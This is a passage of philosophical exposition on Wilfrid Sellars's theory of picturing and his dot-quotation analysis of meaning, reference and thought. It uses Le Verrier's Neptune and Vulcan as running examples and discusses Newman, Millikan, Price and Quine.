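This looks difficult for an ordinary sentence, since "The red tomato is on the brown table" has more words than there are things on view. If "red" had to picture something, the obvious candidate would be redness, and we would have let in an abstract object. Sellars replies that words like "red" and "on" are dispensable. Koons and Sachs illustrate this with a language in which we write a name in bold to show that the thing is red and in italics to show that it is brown, and put one name above another to show that one thing is on top of the other:

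**tomato**
*table*

There are now two marks for two things, and a relation between the marks corresponds to the relation between the things. English does this more clumsily. When we write "is on" between "tomato" and "table", we put the two names in the relation of having "is on" between them. Maps work the bold-and-italic way. The circle for Urbana can show the town's population by its size and the direction of Chicago by its position, without a separate mark for being populous or being north of something.

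Sellars holds that only statements about particular matters of fact picture anything. Moral and mathematical statements can be true without picturing. Shapiro reads Sellars in 1962 as concluding only that correct picturing accompanies truth when a statement is empirical, not that there are several kinds of truth. Shapiro compares isosceles and scalene triangles, which differ in many properties but not in what makes them triangles. A statement can therefore be about the number seven without mapping it, just as "und" can mean *and* without picturing conjunction.

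### Three planets and three marks

The notion of matching structure needs a definition, and an example will show both how it works and how little it demands. Take the planets Mercury, Uranus and Neptune, and suppose that the robot has printed a dot, a cross and a ring in a row from left to right. Let *R(a,b)* say that *a* is nearer the sun than *b*, and let *R\*(x,y)* say that *x* is to the left of *y*. A pairing *f* gives each planet a mark of its own. Under that pairing, the marks correspond in structure to the planets when, whichever *a* and *b* we choose,

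*R(a,b)* if and only if *R\*(f(a), f(b))*

If we pair Mercury with the dot, Uranus with the cross and Neptune with the ring, the condition always holds. If we swap the marks for Mercury and Uranus, it fails, because Mercury is nearer the sun than Uranus but the cross is not to the left of the dot.

There are six ways to pair three planets with three marks, and only one of them works as long as *R\** is "left of". But the definition doesn't require *R\** to be "left of". Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so we can make one to measure for any pairing we like. Whenever *a* is nearer the sun than *b*, we put the pair consisting of *f(a)* and *f(b)*, in that order, into *R\**, and we put in nothing else. The condition then can't fail. Here are the results, with "dot → cross" for the pair whose first member is the dot and whose second is the cross:

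| Mercury | Uranus | Neptune | What *R\** contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| dot | cross | ring | dot → cross, dot → ring, cross → ring |
| dot | ring | cross | dot → ring, dot → cross, ring → cross |
| cross | dot | ring | cross → dot, cross → ring, dot → ring |
| cross | ring | dot | cross → ring, cross → dot, ring → dot |
| ring | dot | cross | ring → dot, ring → cross, dot → cross |
| ring | cross | dot | ring → cross, ring → dot, cross → dot |

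The top row is "left of" and the bottom row is "right of". The rows in between can be ordinary relations too, even though they look artificial. If the robot printed the dot first, then the ring, then the cross, the second row is "printed before". If the ring is the darkest mark and the cross the faintest, the fifth row is "darker than". So we can't save the idea just by excluding artificial relations, because a few marks on paper stand in many ordinary ones.

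The mathematician Max Newman raised the general objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our own experience. Newman answered that any collection with enough members has some relation with a given structure. If we can say only that some relation gives the world that structure, we have learned only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point. The objection also applies to Sellars if picturing requires only that *some* pairing and *some* relation among the marks fit. The robot's tape would then picture the solar system, or any other collection with the right number of members, as well as it pictures the room.

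### What picks out a pairing

Koons and Sachs make much the same point with two bare lists, A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃. A₁ seems to go with B₁ only because of how we have labelled them. In their view, we go wrong by considering the lists apart from any causal connection between them. The robot correlates marks and objects through its behaviour, so we have to look there to find the pairing.

One constraint comes from what causes the robot to print each mark. If it prints a dot when its telescope detects Mercury, a cross for Uranus and a ring for Neptune, then the dot goes with Mercury, whatever other pairing we could write down. Another constraint comes from how the robot uses the marks. If it is planning a voyage and sets aside more fuel for planets whose marks are further to the right, then "left of" is the relation that matters, and which mark is darker or was printed first makes no difference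 to the voyage.

Once we have found *f* and *R\** in this way, whether the condition holds is a question of fact. A robot that had printed the ring to the left of the cross would have a bad map, and it would run out of fuel on the way to Neptune. This seems to me enough to answer Newman, whose objection depends on our being free to choose the relation afterwards. The answer does make matching structure only part of what makes something a picture, as Sellars had already said when he compared the tape to a gramophone record.

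It is less clear that causes and uses can account for mistakes. If a mark pictures whatever prompted it, the robot can't go wrong. Suppose it prints "triangular object" in response to an odd echo from a round boulder. The boulder prompted the record, so the record would correctly picture the boulder. We want to call this a mistake, so we need a standard that this record fails to meet.

Sellars raised a version of this problem himself in *Naturalism and Ontology* (1980). Picturing is supposed to be a natural relation, but "correct" is an evaluative word, so how can there be a correct picture? He answers that when people accept a principle about what is correct, their behaviour becomes uniform in a way that fits it. Adults encourage children to say "red" in response to red things and discourage them from saying it in response to blue ones. The children form a habit, and such habits link the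 sounds with the things. We need evaluative language to state the principle, but picturing itself consists in the habits.

That works fairly well for children, because adults correct them. Nobody has corrected the robot, and habits alone don't distinguish mistakes from correct responses. If the robot responds to boulders of a certain shape with "triangular object" every time, that is as much a habit as its response to triangles, and we could say that its mark pictures things that are either triangular or boulders of that shape. If we appeal to what its designers wanted, the standard comes from them and not from the causal process that Sellars describes.

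Koons and Sachs look for the answer in failed action. They imagine a woman, Isabella, whose map of the world puts Chicago south of Urbana and who believes that dipping a match in water will light it. She drives south and doesn't reach Chicago, and the match stays unlit. Her map led her to expect otherwise, so she has a practical need to revise it. Koons and Sachs think that this kind of pressure makes maps fit the world better over time.

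I find this persuasive about how maps improve, but it doesn't fully explain what makes Isabella's map wrong. Putting the mark on the south side of Urbana is a mistake only if the mark stands for Chicago, so the example assumes that we have already paired the mark with the city. Perhaps her other habits establish that pairing. She also uses the mark when she sees a Chicago road sign or meets someone from the city, and we could say that her map is wrong about where Chicago is because so many of these other responses tie the mark to Chicago. But then she can be wrong only if most of her other responses are right. Her failure to reach Chicago also doesn't show which part of the map to change, and the map may be fine, since she may not have set out from Urbana.

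Koons and Sachs's account of action helps more with another difficulty. Sellars says that a map has no words for actions. It shows that Chicago is north of Urbana but contains nothing like "turn right", and it seems odd that people should use something purely descriptive to find their way. Koons and Sachs extend Sellars's idea of material inference to practical reasoning. Just as the shopper goes from "This is red" to "This is coloured" without a further premise, someone who sees an angry hippopotamus charging at her goes straight from seeing it to getting out of the way. She may not notice the fine view or the wild orchids, because what stands out for her depends on what she cares about, which at that moment is staying alive.

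They treat the purely descriptive map as an abstraction from this kind of activity. We can say that an animal's inner state represents a brown lion crouching in tall grass if we consider only how the state matches what is out there, and that it represents a dangerous lion if we also consider how it makes the animal run. This fits the robot, whose marks were never a picture apart from what it did with them. But it also brings picturing very close to role, because what makes a token a picture is exactly what was supposed to give a word its meaning.

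### Whether the relation has come back

Sellars could therefore be accused of bringing back what he denied. He said that aboutness was not a relation between a thought and an object, but he now says that a thinker's inner states must stand in a relation to objects. In "Being and Being Known" he says that the mind can signify the real world only if this relation holds.

Sellars holds that the relation between the German word "rot" and red things is real but is not aboutness. When we say what the word means, we don't mention the habits that connect it with red things, just as we don't mention the board when we call a piece a pawn.

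Suppose the robot prints four dots in a square whenever there is lightning. Someone can discover that the dots picture flashes of lightning by examining the machine and its surroundings to trace what prompts the dots and what follows them. Someone who says that the dots *mean* lightning uses our word "lightning" to classify them with that word. The same habits lie behind both statements, and the evidence may be the same, but the second person is comparing the dots with a word rather than with events in the sky.

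Chisholm's two tests support Sellars here. If a mark pictures Neptune, then Neptune exists, because otherwise the mark would have nothing to be paired with. And if Neptune is the point of light missing from the Berlin chart, then a mark that pictures Neptune also pictures that point of light, whatever anyone believes. Picturing therefore passes both tests, as "left of" does. "Thought of", as we ordinarily use it to say what is on someone's mind, fails both, so it is hard to see how it could be the same relation as picturing.

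This reply did not satisfy all of Sellars's followers. Jay Rosenberg defended picturing in 1974, gave it up in 1980 and accepted it again in 2007. Richard Rorty had been a committed Sellarsian for twenty years when he criticized Rosenberg's book in 1979. *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’* (Sachs, 2018) traces the start of Rorty's move away from Sellars to that criticism. Rorty objected that we could check such a correspondence only from a point of view outside all human thought, where we could compare language with the unconceptualized world, and that nobody can occupy such a point of view.

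The complaint seems wrong about the robot, since an engineer can compare the tape with the room. But it is right about our own language as a whole, and Rosenberg accepted this. He wrote that to know whether "*a* is red" pictures correctly, we only have to find out whether *a* is red. So picturing can't give us a test of truth beyond our ordinary ways of finding things out. It might still explain why those ways serve us as well as they do, just as the engineer can explain why the robot rarely bumps into walls. Koons and Sachs also hold that we have access to the world only through our concepts, but that a mismatch between the two can still cause us trouble and so lead us to change our concepts.

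Robert Brandom, whose own theory of meaning grew out of Sellars's, says he never understood how natural relations of picturing were connected with the rule-governed practices that give words their meaning. He recalls that he and Sellars discussed the connection more than once, and that Sellars eventually confessed he didn't clearly understand it either.

The Australian philosopher Huw Price thinks we should stop using one notion of representation for both purposes. In *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013) he distinguishes e-representation from i-representation, and he finds the beginnings of the distinction in Sellars. The "e" suggests "environment". Something e-represents if its function is to vary with something in its surroundings, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the fuel level. The "i" suggests "internal" or "inferential", and something i-represents if it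 has the right place in a system of reasoning. "Promises ought to be kept" i-represents, since people infer things from it and give reasons for it, but Price sees no need to look for a moral fact that it tracks.

Price's distinction differs slightly from the one between picturing and signifying. A smoke alarm e-represents, but it has only two states and so hardly any structure with which to picture a house on fire. Price also allows one without the other more freely than Sellars does, since Sellars thought there would be no signifying of the real world without picturing. Price explains how a gauge can go wrong. A needle stuck at "full" still has the job of varying with the fuel, but it isn't doing that job. The gauge has a job because somebody built it for one. Nobody built Le Verrier's brain, so we still need to explain what gives it a job it can fail to do.

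### A mapping with a history

To explain where such jobs come from, Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars at Yale, compares them with the functions of bodily organs in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts now. A heart that can't pump is still for pumping, so it is defective.

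Millikan applies this to signs using the example of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and fly out. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and features of its timing correspond to the distance. As Newman's argument implies, there are many ways to pair dances with places, but the watching bees would have starved if they had followed most of them. One pairing matched dances with places where there was nectar, which explains why the bees' response to dances has survived. For Millikan, that history fixes the rule for the dance, and a dance today is about the place that the rule assigns to it.

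This makes misrepresentation easy to explain. If a bee dances for the wrong place, perhaps because an experimenter has interfered with it, the dance is still about the place that the rule gives, even though there is no nectar there. Neither what prompted the dance nor the other bees' failure to find nectar changes what it is about. This explanation is much better than anything Sellars's robot example offers by itself. A robot that responds to boulders as if they were triangles would be making a mistake if its responses exist because they worked with triangles.

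Sellars distinguished aboutness from mapping, which he held to be a natural relation. Millikan says that aboutness consists in mapping with the right history of use. James O'Shea describes the resulting division among Sellars's heirs. Millikan defends mapping against Rorty and Brandom, who reject it, but she rejects the view, which Brandom defends, that norms of inference give words their meaning. O'Shea thinks that mapping and norms of inference can be reunited in one account.

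Suppose that a freak accident in a factory assembled a perfect copy of Sellars's robot. The copy would move about, print records, avoid walls and plan its voyages as well as the original. Sellars could say that its tape pictures the room, since he appeals to the robot's wiring and habits. But Millikan has to deny that the marks on the tape are about anything, at least until the copy has acquired a history of its own. Perhaps we should accept this, as we might accept that a rock shaped exactly like a heart isn't for pumping, but it is harder to accept when the robot is steering around the furniture.

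Vulcan is a harder case for anyone who relies on causes to explain what a thought pictures. Le Verrier's thoughts of Vulcan were prompted by Mercury's unexplained motion, which was caused by the curvature of spacetime around the sun. If a thought pictured its original cause, Le Verrier would have been picturing that curvature for eighteen years, yet nobody would say he was thinking about it. The requirement of matching structure rules it out. Le Verrier gave Vulcan a position, a size and an orbit in his notes, and the mark for Vulcan pictures nothing because nothing near the sun has these properties.

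Le Verrier had put Neptune about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and the true figure is about 30. The error hardly affected the direction in which Galle had to look in the autumn of 1846. Since maps can be more or less accurate, we can say that Le Verrier's figures pictured Neptune's direction well and its distance badly. There was no Vulcan for his figures to picture, well or badly. Picturing therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the phrase "a thought of" could not do, and it explains why the astronomers who watched the sun on the dates he gave them saw no planet cross it.

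But if picturing, or mapping of any kind, were all there was to aboutness, Le Verrier's thoughts of Vulcan would not have been about anything. Millikan can say how his first conjectures could have a definite content and still be false. A bee can dance for a place that no bee has danced for before, because the rule covers new combinations of angle and timing. Similarly, "There is a planet inside Mercury's orbit" combines words that each have a useful history. The name "Vulcan" is harder to treat this way. It never helped its users succeed by mapping onto a planet, so it lacks the kind of history that gave the bee's dance its rule. Millikan could say that the name was short for a description, but that would take her back to Russell, and Le Verrier kept using the name while he repeatedly changed the description.

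Sellars can easily say what the thoughts were of, because they had a role in Le Verrier's reasoning that we can pick out with our own word "Vulcan". Price can say that they i-represented but did not e-represent. But neither has yet explained what sort of word "Vulcan" is when we use it to pick out a role, or what standard separates correct from incorrect uses of a word when the user is a person, who has no designer.

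## 1963–1974: how "means", "stands for" and "of" classify instead of relating

Sellars takes the word "Vulcan" in the phrase "a thought of Vulcan" to be a sample. A customer who brings in a flake of old paint and asks for a tin in "this colour" uses the flake to show which colour she wants, without needing to name the colour or know anything about light. Sellars thinks we use our own word "Vulcan" in much the same way, to show which kind of thought Le Verrier had, namely one in which something played the role that "Vulcan" plays for us.

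In 1956 Sellars could explain what "'Rot' means red" conveys, but not what it states. He worked out the grammar of such sentences in "Abstract Entities" (1963) and applied it to thought, reference and truth in *Science and Metaphysics* (1968). "Meaning as Functional Classification" (1974) gives the plainest version of the analysis.

### "Und" and the lion

Sellars works from a sentence he calls an old chestnut:

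- "Und" (in German) means and.

The sentence's subject is a singular term, so it looks like the name of one thing. The last word is also odd, because this "and" doesn't join anything.

German books contain millions of "und"s, so the subject doesn't name any one printed mark. Sellars thinks it is also a mistake, and one that has done great damage, to say that it names the word itself, considered as an abstract object with all those marks as its instances. "Means" would then connect this object to another one. He avoids the mistake by looking at how we talk about animals. When a zoologist writes "The lion is tawny", the sentence means roughly that all lions are tawny, and it doesn't describe one particular lion or an abstract Lion. Sellars calls "the lion" in this use a distributive singular term, because what we say with it applies to the members of a kind one by one. The phrase also has other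 uses, as in "The lion once roamed the western plains", which doesn't mean that all lions did.

If the subject of the German example is a distributive singular term as well, we can replace it with a plural:

- "Und"s (in German) mean and.

Sellars objects to putting the last word in quotation marks. From "'Und' means 'and'" we learn only that two words have the same meaning, while the original sentence gives us the meaning. If the quoted version were translated into French, the word "and" would stay in English, and a reader who knew only French would learn that a German word matches an English one without learning what either means.

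Sellars's solution is dot quotation. Dots around a word form a common noun that is true of any token, in any language, that does the job the word does in ours. With this noun we can finish the analysis:

- "Und"s (in German) are •and•s.

Because "means" has turned into "are" in the new sentence, Sellars concludes that "means" is a special form of the copula, the "is" that joins subject and predicate in "Fido is a dog". The French translator can easily translate the new sentence, because "et" between dots forms a noun true of the same tokens as "and" between dots. So the statement isn't about English, even though an English speaker has to use an English sample, and "a thought of Vulcan" needn't be about English either.

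Even if "means" is a kind of "is", meaning could still be a relation if "is" expresses one. Bergmann, who treated "means" as a special logical tie, also believed in a tie between a thing and its properties. In a note, Sellars calls him consistent, though mistaken, and admits that he is himself assuming without argument that "is" stands for no such tie. Sellars's reason comes from his earlier work on predicates. If we can say that a tomato is red by writing its name in bold, then "is red" doesn't have to introduce a second item for the tomato to be tied to. His case against treating meaning as a relation therefore depends on this account of predicates.

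### The sample and what makes it match

A sortal is a noun for things we can count, such as "lion" or "pawn". Sellars calls "•and•" an illustrating sortal because it picks out a kind by giving an example instead of a description. Ordinary quotation marks can also form sortals, as when a printer counts six "and"s on a page, but these group tokens largely by shape. "Rot" has the same shape in English and German, but dot quotation classifies English "rot"s as •decay•s and German "rot"s as •red•s, along with French "rouge"s.

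We could explain "und" by listing rules instead of giving a sample. A German speaker may go from "A und B" to either "A" or "B", and from "A" and "B" together to "A und B". That list is short, but nobody could write one for "red". Sellars thinks we could in principle describe all the regularities that make up a language without saying what any word means. In practice we use samples, which rely on the listener already knowing how to use a word like "red".

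This suggests a difference between what makes a classification correct and what someone states by making it. A flake of paint matches a wall because of their pigments and the way human eyes work. A customer who asks for "this colour" doesn't mention pigments, though they make one tin right and another wrong. Similarly, German "und"s are •and•s because of what German speakers infer and what they refuse to combine, but we can classify the word without describing these habits.

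The classification still implies that the speaker has the relevant habits. In one of Sellars's examples, Tom is disposed to think aloud "It is raining and it is not raining", in all seriousness and when the weather matters to him. It would be absurd to report that Tom said "It is not raining", because his "not" isn't a •not•, even though he may have produced the right sounds. Sellars holds that avoiding certain combinations matters much more to meaning than producing others.

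A critic could object that treating meaning as classification only hides the relations, since "aunt" classifies a person by her relation to a niece or nephew. Sellars can accept that roles are made of relations. A •red• is related to other words, to tomatoes and to people's reaching for them. He denies that meaning consists in one relation between each representing and the thing it represents. "Und" has many relations to other words but needs none to an object called Conjunction. Unlike an aunt, who must have a niece or nephew, a name can be a •Vulcan• when there is no Vulcan.

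"Red" is a harder case. A word that speakers never connected with red things wouldn't be a •red•, so this part of the role looks like the relation between "aunt" and "niece". Arguably, whoever calls a word a •red• also attributes to it whatever being a •red• involves, whether or not they have it in mind, just as someone who calls a liquid water may be attributing a chemical structure she has never heard of. If that is right, the line between the grounds and the statement is less sharp than Sellars needs it to be. But the statement would then attribute many connections to the word, most of them with other words, and the link with red things would be only one of them.

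### Triangularity and the poor man's club

"Means" is not the only verb that seems to relate words to things. Consider:

- "Dreieckig" (in German) stands for triangularity.

Sellars accepts the sentence but denies that "stands for" relates a German word to a property. The noun "triangularity" appears to name something, and a Platonist would say it names a property that exists outside space and time and that road signs and sails can share. Sellars supports his own interpretation with a sentence that logicians had largely ignored: "The pub is the poor man's club."

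This has a singular term on each side of "is", but it doesn't identify one thing with another, as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" does. There is no particular pub that is the same building as a particular club. The sentence means roughly that pubs are poor men's clubs, so both of its singular terms are distributive. Sellars analyses the German example in the same way:

1. "Dreieckig" (in German) stands for triangularity.
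2. The "dreieckig" (in German) is the •triangular•.
3. "Dreieckig"s (in German) are •triangular•s.

"Stands for" is therefore another form of "is", and "triangularity" is another way of writing "the •triangular•". The ending "-ity" does what the dots and "the" do together. Sellars extends this to "-ness", "-hood" and "-tion", and to the "that" in "that 2 + 2 = 4".

*Introduction to Wilfrid Sellars*, which accompanies the lectures he gave at Notre Dame between 1969 and 1986, compares "the lion", "triangularity" and "the 'city'" as phrases that each cover many particulars. "The lion" covers lions, and "the 'city'" covers tokens of a word. For Sellars, "triangularity" also covers words, such as "dreieckig", rather than the triangular things we would expect, such as road signs.

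Sellars uses truth to connect the word "triangularity" with the road sign. He reads "Triangularity is true of this sign" as, roughly, "A •triangular• joined to a name for this sign makes a true statement." Such a statement is true if the sign is triangular. "'Dreieckig' means triangular" already classifies the German word without using the noun "triangularity". Sellars thinks we have the noun because it lets us connect that classification with truth.

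Sellars also diagnoses the Platonist's mistake. The noun "triangularity" covers "dreieckig" and its French counterpart as well as "triangular", so it isn't about any particular language. Philosophers notice this and conclude that the noun must be about something other than language.

Sellars reports that people often asked him what he gained by this, since it replaced triangularity with functions, roles and rules, which seem just as abstract. He answered in 1974 that he had abandoned only the picture of the word "triangularity" as a label on an eternal object. We can still say that there is such a thing as triangularity, as long as we drop that picture.

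O'Shea, in *On Sellars's Analytic-Kantian Conception of Categories as Classifying Conceptual Roles*, adds a reply from Sellars's later correspondence with the philosopher Michael Loux. Words for roles get the same treatment as "triangularity". We can restate "The role of 'and' is simpler than the role of 'red'" as a claim that •and•s have simpler rules than •red•s, and if someone worries about rules, we can talk instead about what speakers ought and ought not to do with •and•s and •red•s. Each restatement may introduce new abstract nouns, but Sellars only needs to be able to remove any one of them when somebody asks about it, not all of them at once.

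Mathematics gives Sellars more trouble. O'Shea mentions the real numbers and set theory among the difficult cases. Any expression is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock, so we could arrange all possible expressions in one endless list. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the real numbers, so most of them have no expression of their own. It is therefore hard to see how to turn talk about all the real numbers into talk about tokens and their roles. The American logician W. V. Quine had once hoped to do without abstract objects but gave up because mathematics seemed to require them, and he told Sellars that he would otherwise have been on his side.

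This is a serious objection to Sellars's larger aim of explaining away all abstract objects, but a much weaker one to his account of "means". Someone could believe that real numbers exist independently of any language and still agree that "und"s are •and•s, or that we classify Le Verrier's thought when we say it was of Vulcan.

### How much alike two roles have to be

German chess players call the queen the *Dame*. It moves as our queen does, so we say without hesitation that the *Dame* is the queen. We would say the same if the pieces looked nothing like ours. Sellars liked to imagine a Texan version of chess called Tess, and we can suppose that Texans play it with cars in a field. Two games count as the same, according to Sellars, if we can describe their correct moves and positions abstractly enough for one description to fit both. He proposes a parallel rule for properties:

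*f*-ness = *g*-ness exactly when •*f*•s and •*g*•s obey the same rules

Roles can also be more or less alike. A bishop's role is more like a castle's than a knight's, since bishops and castles both slide along lines and knights jump. The bowler's role in cricket is like the pitcher's in baseball. This gives Sellars an answer to the worry that no German word ever has exactly the role of an English one. Two roles can count as the same if they are similar enough, and how similar they must be depends on why we are comparing them.

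His example is "or". When we use it inclusively, "A or B" allows that both are true, and when we use it exclusively, it doesn't. Imagine that Germans used "oder" only inclusively and that we used "or" only exclusively. The two words would agree on some inferences and not on others:

| Inference | German "oder" | English "or" |
|---|---|---|
| from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" | good | good |
| from "A" to "A or B" | good | bad |
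| from "A or B" and "A" to "not B" | bad | good |

Someone translating a detective story, in which the inspector rules out one suspect after another, needs only the inference in the top row, so she can classify "oder"s as •or•s. Someone translating a menu has to know whether a customer who takes the soup may also have the salad, so for her "oder"s are similar to •or•s but are not •or•s. Sellars thinks both translators can be right. The first uses "•or•" for a broad kind with an inclusive and an exclusive variety, even though the "or" in her own English is an example of only the exclusive one.

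The history of science provides real cases. Talk of isosceles triangularity is about •isosceles triangular•s, phrases in which one word modifies another. Talk of Euclidean triangularity is about Euclidean •triangular•s, words that do the job of "triangular" under Euclid's principles. The dots enclose different expressions, even though both look like varieties of triangularity. In Euclid's geometry the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and in Riemann's they add up to more. Classifying "triangular" as a •triangular• in both geometries ignores this difference. Physicists before and after Einstein likewise used "simultaneous" under different principles. We can count all of their tokens as •simultaneous•s, or specify which theory we mean.

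We need this flexibility for "Vulcan". Le Verrier used the name to conclude that a dark spot should cross the sun from time to time. We conclude that no such spot will appear, because we know there is no such planet. If a •Vulcan• had to match our word in every respect, none of Le Verrier's thoughts would have been of Vulcan. So we have to take only part of our word's role as the standard, roughly the part we keep when we tell the story of his search, namely that Vulcan is a planet, that it moves inside Mercury's orbit and that it pulls Mercury off course.

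The same flexibility helps explain why Le Verrier's thoughts were all of one Vulcan even though he kept changing its orbit, which was a problem for Meinong's theory. For Sellars, the thoughts belong together because they are alike in that Mercury's unexplained motion prompted them all and they all led him to look for something crossing the sun. A biographer will therefore count them as one kind. An astronomer who wants to know why a particular prediction failed may distinguish the early •Vulcan•s from the late ones, much as we distinguish Euclidean •triangular•s from Riemannian ones.

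This view has a drawback. Suppose another astronomer had never heard of Le Verrier but also guessed that a planet lay inside Mercury's orbit. On Sellars's view, whether she was thinking of Vulcan depends on what we want to know, and there may be no further fact to settle it. That seems acceptable for Vulcan but less so for Neptune. In Neptune's case, we want to say that two astronomers were thinking of the same planet if there was one planet they were both thinking of, however differently they reasoned about it.

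### Le Verrier's thoughts

To extend this account from words to thoughts, Sellars borrows a distinction from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman. Some theories of meaning treat language as something we think in, others as a means of communication, and others as a way of doing things such as promising. Harman argued that a theory of communication presupposes a theory of thought, because people communicate their thoughts. Sellars wants a theory of language as something we think in, and he starts with a deliberately crude one. He supposes that to think that it is raining is just to say so candidly, or to be about to say so. A speaker who talks "candidly" is thinking out loud, not trying to inform or deceive anybody.

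Sellars calls this model Verbal Behaviorism and says it is radically oversimplified. His own view is still the one in the story of Jones, which includes silent inner episodes. But the model shows how the classification works, because it treats a report of what someone thinks as simply a report of what he says or is about to say. The same dot-quoted nouns then apply to the inner episodes. As O'Shea explains, such a noun is true of any item with the right role, whether it belongs to a language or to a system of mental representations.

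"Le Verrier thought that Vulcan disturbs Mercury" therefore becomes "Le Verrier had a •Vulcan disturbs Mercury• thought". The word "that" marks what follows as a sample. Sellars suggests that we could turn a quoted sentence into a verb, since in "Jones says 'It is raining'" the quoted words describe how Jones spoke. Similarly, "She danced a waltz" seems to relate a dancer to a waltz, but "She waltzed" gives the same information and refers only to the dancer.

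The phrase we have been trying to explain since Le Verrier first looked for his second planet comes out like this:

- a thought of Vulcan
- a •Vulcan• thought

The dots turn "Vulcan" into part of the name of a kind, as "queen's" is part of the name of a kind in "queen's pawn". Sellars believes that thoughts are processes in the nervous system, but someone who calls a thought a •Vulcan• thought describes only its role, not what it is made of. He thinks traditional accounts of what a thought is like in itself are so empty because philosophers described thoughts by comparing them to speech and used only what the comparison implies about roles.

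This explains the result of Chisholm's existence test. From "Galle observed Neptune" we may infer that there is something Galle observed, because "Neptune" names a planet there. In "Le Verrier had a •Vulcan• thought", "Vulcan" doesn't name anything, so we can't infer that Vulcan exists. The denial, "Le Verrier never had a •Vulcan• thought", is false, but we couldn't infer whether Vulcan exists from either its truth or its falsehood. Similarly, we can't infer that Neptune exists from the fact that somebody had a •Neptune• thought. We know that it exists from telescope observations.

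It still seems right to say that Le Verrier was thinking of *something*, but this need not bring back the missing object, because "something" can take the place of a classification as well as a name. If we hear that someone danced something, we can ask what it was, and "a waltz" is a good answer. Likewise, "Le Verrier was thinking of something" can mean that he had a thought of some kind, which we could specify with a dot-quoted word. If Lescarbault and Le Verrier were thinking of the same thing, they both had •Vulcan• thoughts.

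"Le Verrier was thinking of a planet" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that he had an •a planet• thought, which is true of his work on both Uranus and Mercury. It can also mean that there was a planet he was thinking of, which is true of his work on Uranus but false of his work on Mercury.

The analysis also explains why, in the substitution test, we could not replace "the planet disturbing Uranus" with "the point of light missing from the Berlin chart" when reporting what Le Verrier had in mind in August 1846. He had •the planet disturbing Uranus• thoughts, and the two descriptions have different roles. Errors in the predicted positions of Uranus prompted the first. The second implies that the chart was incomplete, and only a comparison between the chart and the sky could have prompted it. Astronomers learned from Galle's discovery that both descriptions fit the same planet,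 but the discovery did not give the descriptions the same role.

Some substitutions do work. Challis used the name "Oceanus", which had much the same role as "Neptune", so we can report his thoughts of Oceanus as thoughts of Neptune without misrepresenting them. On Sellars's analysis, a substitution is safe when the two words have the same role, and it isn't enough that they apply to the same planet. Frege reached a similar result by distinguishing a name's sense from what it refers to. Sellars keeps the distinction but identifies a sense with a role, so the thinker doesn't have to be related to a sense either.

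### Venice and the Queen of the Adriatic

We sometimes substitute one word for another only because both apply to the same thing. Strictly, Le Verrier had no •Neptune• thoughts in August 1846, because nobody had yet named the planet and he had only descriptions of it. But we can naturally say that he was already thinking of Neptune, or even of the point of light that Galle was about to find. "Refers" allows this kind of substitution all the time, so it is hard to explain without a relation between words and things.

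The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Sellars illustrates his treatment of reference with two German expressions that refer to Venice, the name "Venedig" and the description "die Königin der Adria" (the Queen of the Adriatic). If "refers to" meant the same as "means", both would be •Venice•s. "Venedig"s are •Venice•s, but "die Königin der Adria"s are not. Unlike "Venice", the description is made up of several words with meanings of their own, and its role differs accordingly.

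In *Science and Metaphysics* Sellars therefore analyses "refers" in two steps:

- For some *S*, "Venedig" stands for *S*, and *S* is materially equivalent to •Venice•.
- For some *S*, "die Königin der Adria" stands for *S*, and *S* is materially equivalent to •Venice•.

The letter *S* is a placeholder for dot-quoted nouns, and so for senses. We can replace it with "•Venice•" in the sentence about "Venedig" and with "•the Queen of the Adriatic•" in the other. Two predicates are materially equivalent if they are true of the same things, whatever their roles. For names and descriptions, the natural test is whether putting "is" between them makes a true statement. "Venice is the Queen of the Adriatic" is true, so the two senses are materially equivalent even though they are not the same.

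This explains why substitution is allowed. Venice is also the capital of the Veneto, so •Venice• is materially equivalent to •the capital of the Veneto•. If *S* is materially equivalent to •Venice•, it is also materially equivalent to •the capital of the Veneto•. "Venedig" therefore refers to the capital of the Veneto, even if the Germans who use the name have never heard of the region.

For Sellars, saying "for some *S*" does not commit us to the existence of senses. It means that we could get a true sentence by putting a suitable expression in place of *S*. Quine thought that we are committed to the existence of whatever "for some" ranges over, but according to the Stanford entry, Sellars rejected this test. He thought that we are committed to the kinds of thing that we can name and classify in our basic statements about the world, and senses are not among them.

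The analysis extends to thoughts. Le Verrier was thinking of Neptune in August 1846 if, for some *S*, he had *S* thoughts then and *S* is materially equivalent to •Neptune•. He was, since *S* can be •the planet disturbing Uranus•. By substitution, it is also true that he was thinking of the point of light missing from the Berlin chart. This is false only if we mean to say how he was thinking. So Sellars can accept both of the things we want to say about Neptune. He can also say that two astronomers who reasoned differently were thinking of the same planet, which similarity of role alone could not guarantee.

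A definition of material equivalence has to account for empty names such as "Vulcan". Suppose two names are materially equivalent if exactly the same things are true of what they name. Many logicians count every simple statement containing an empty name as false. On that rule, nothing is true of Vulcan or of Zeus, so the two names would be equivalent and "Vulcan" would refer to Zeus. The test with "is" avoids this, since "Vulcan is Zeus" isn't true. Whether "Vulcan" refers to Vulcan on this test depends on the logic. If "Vulcan is Vulcan" is true because every statement of that form is, then "Vulcan" refers to Vulcan, and reference fails the existence test just as thinking-of does. If it is false because there is no Vulcan, then "Vulcan" refers to nothing. The second result fits better with how most people use "refers", but it depends on a decision about empty names that the formula doesn't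 settle.

### Whether truth brings the relation back

•Venice• and •the Queen of the Adriatic• are materially equivalent because it is true that Venice is the Queen of the Adriatic. Sellars therefore uses truth to explain reference. On many accounts, truth is a relation between words and the world, and if he had to accept one of these accounts, his explanation of reference would still depend on such a relation.

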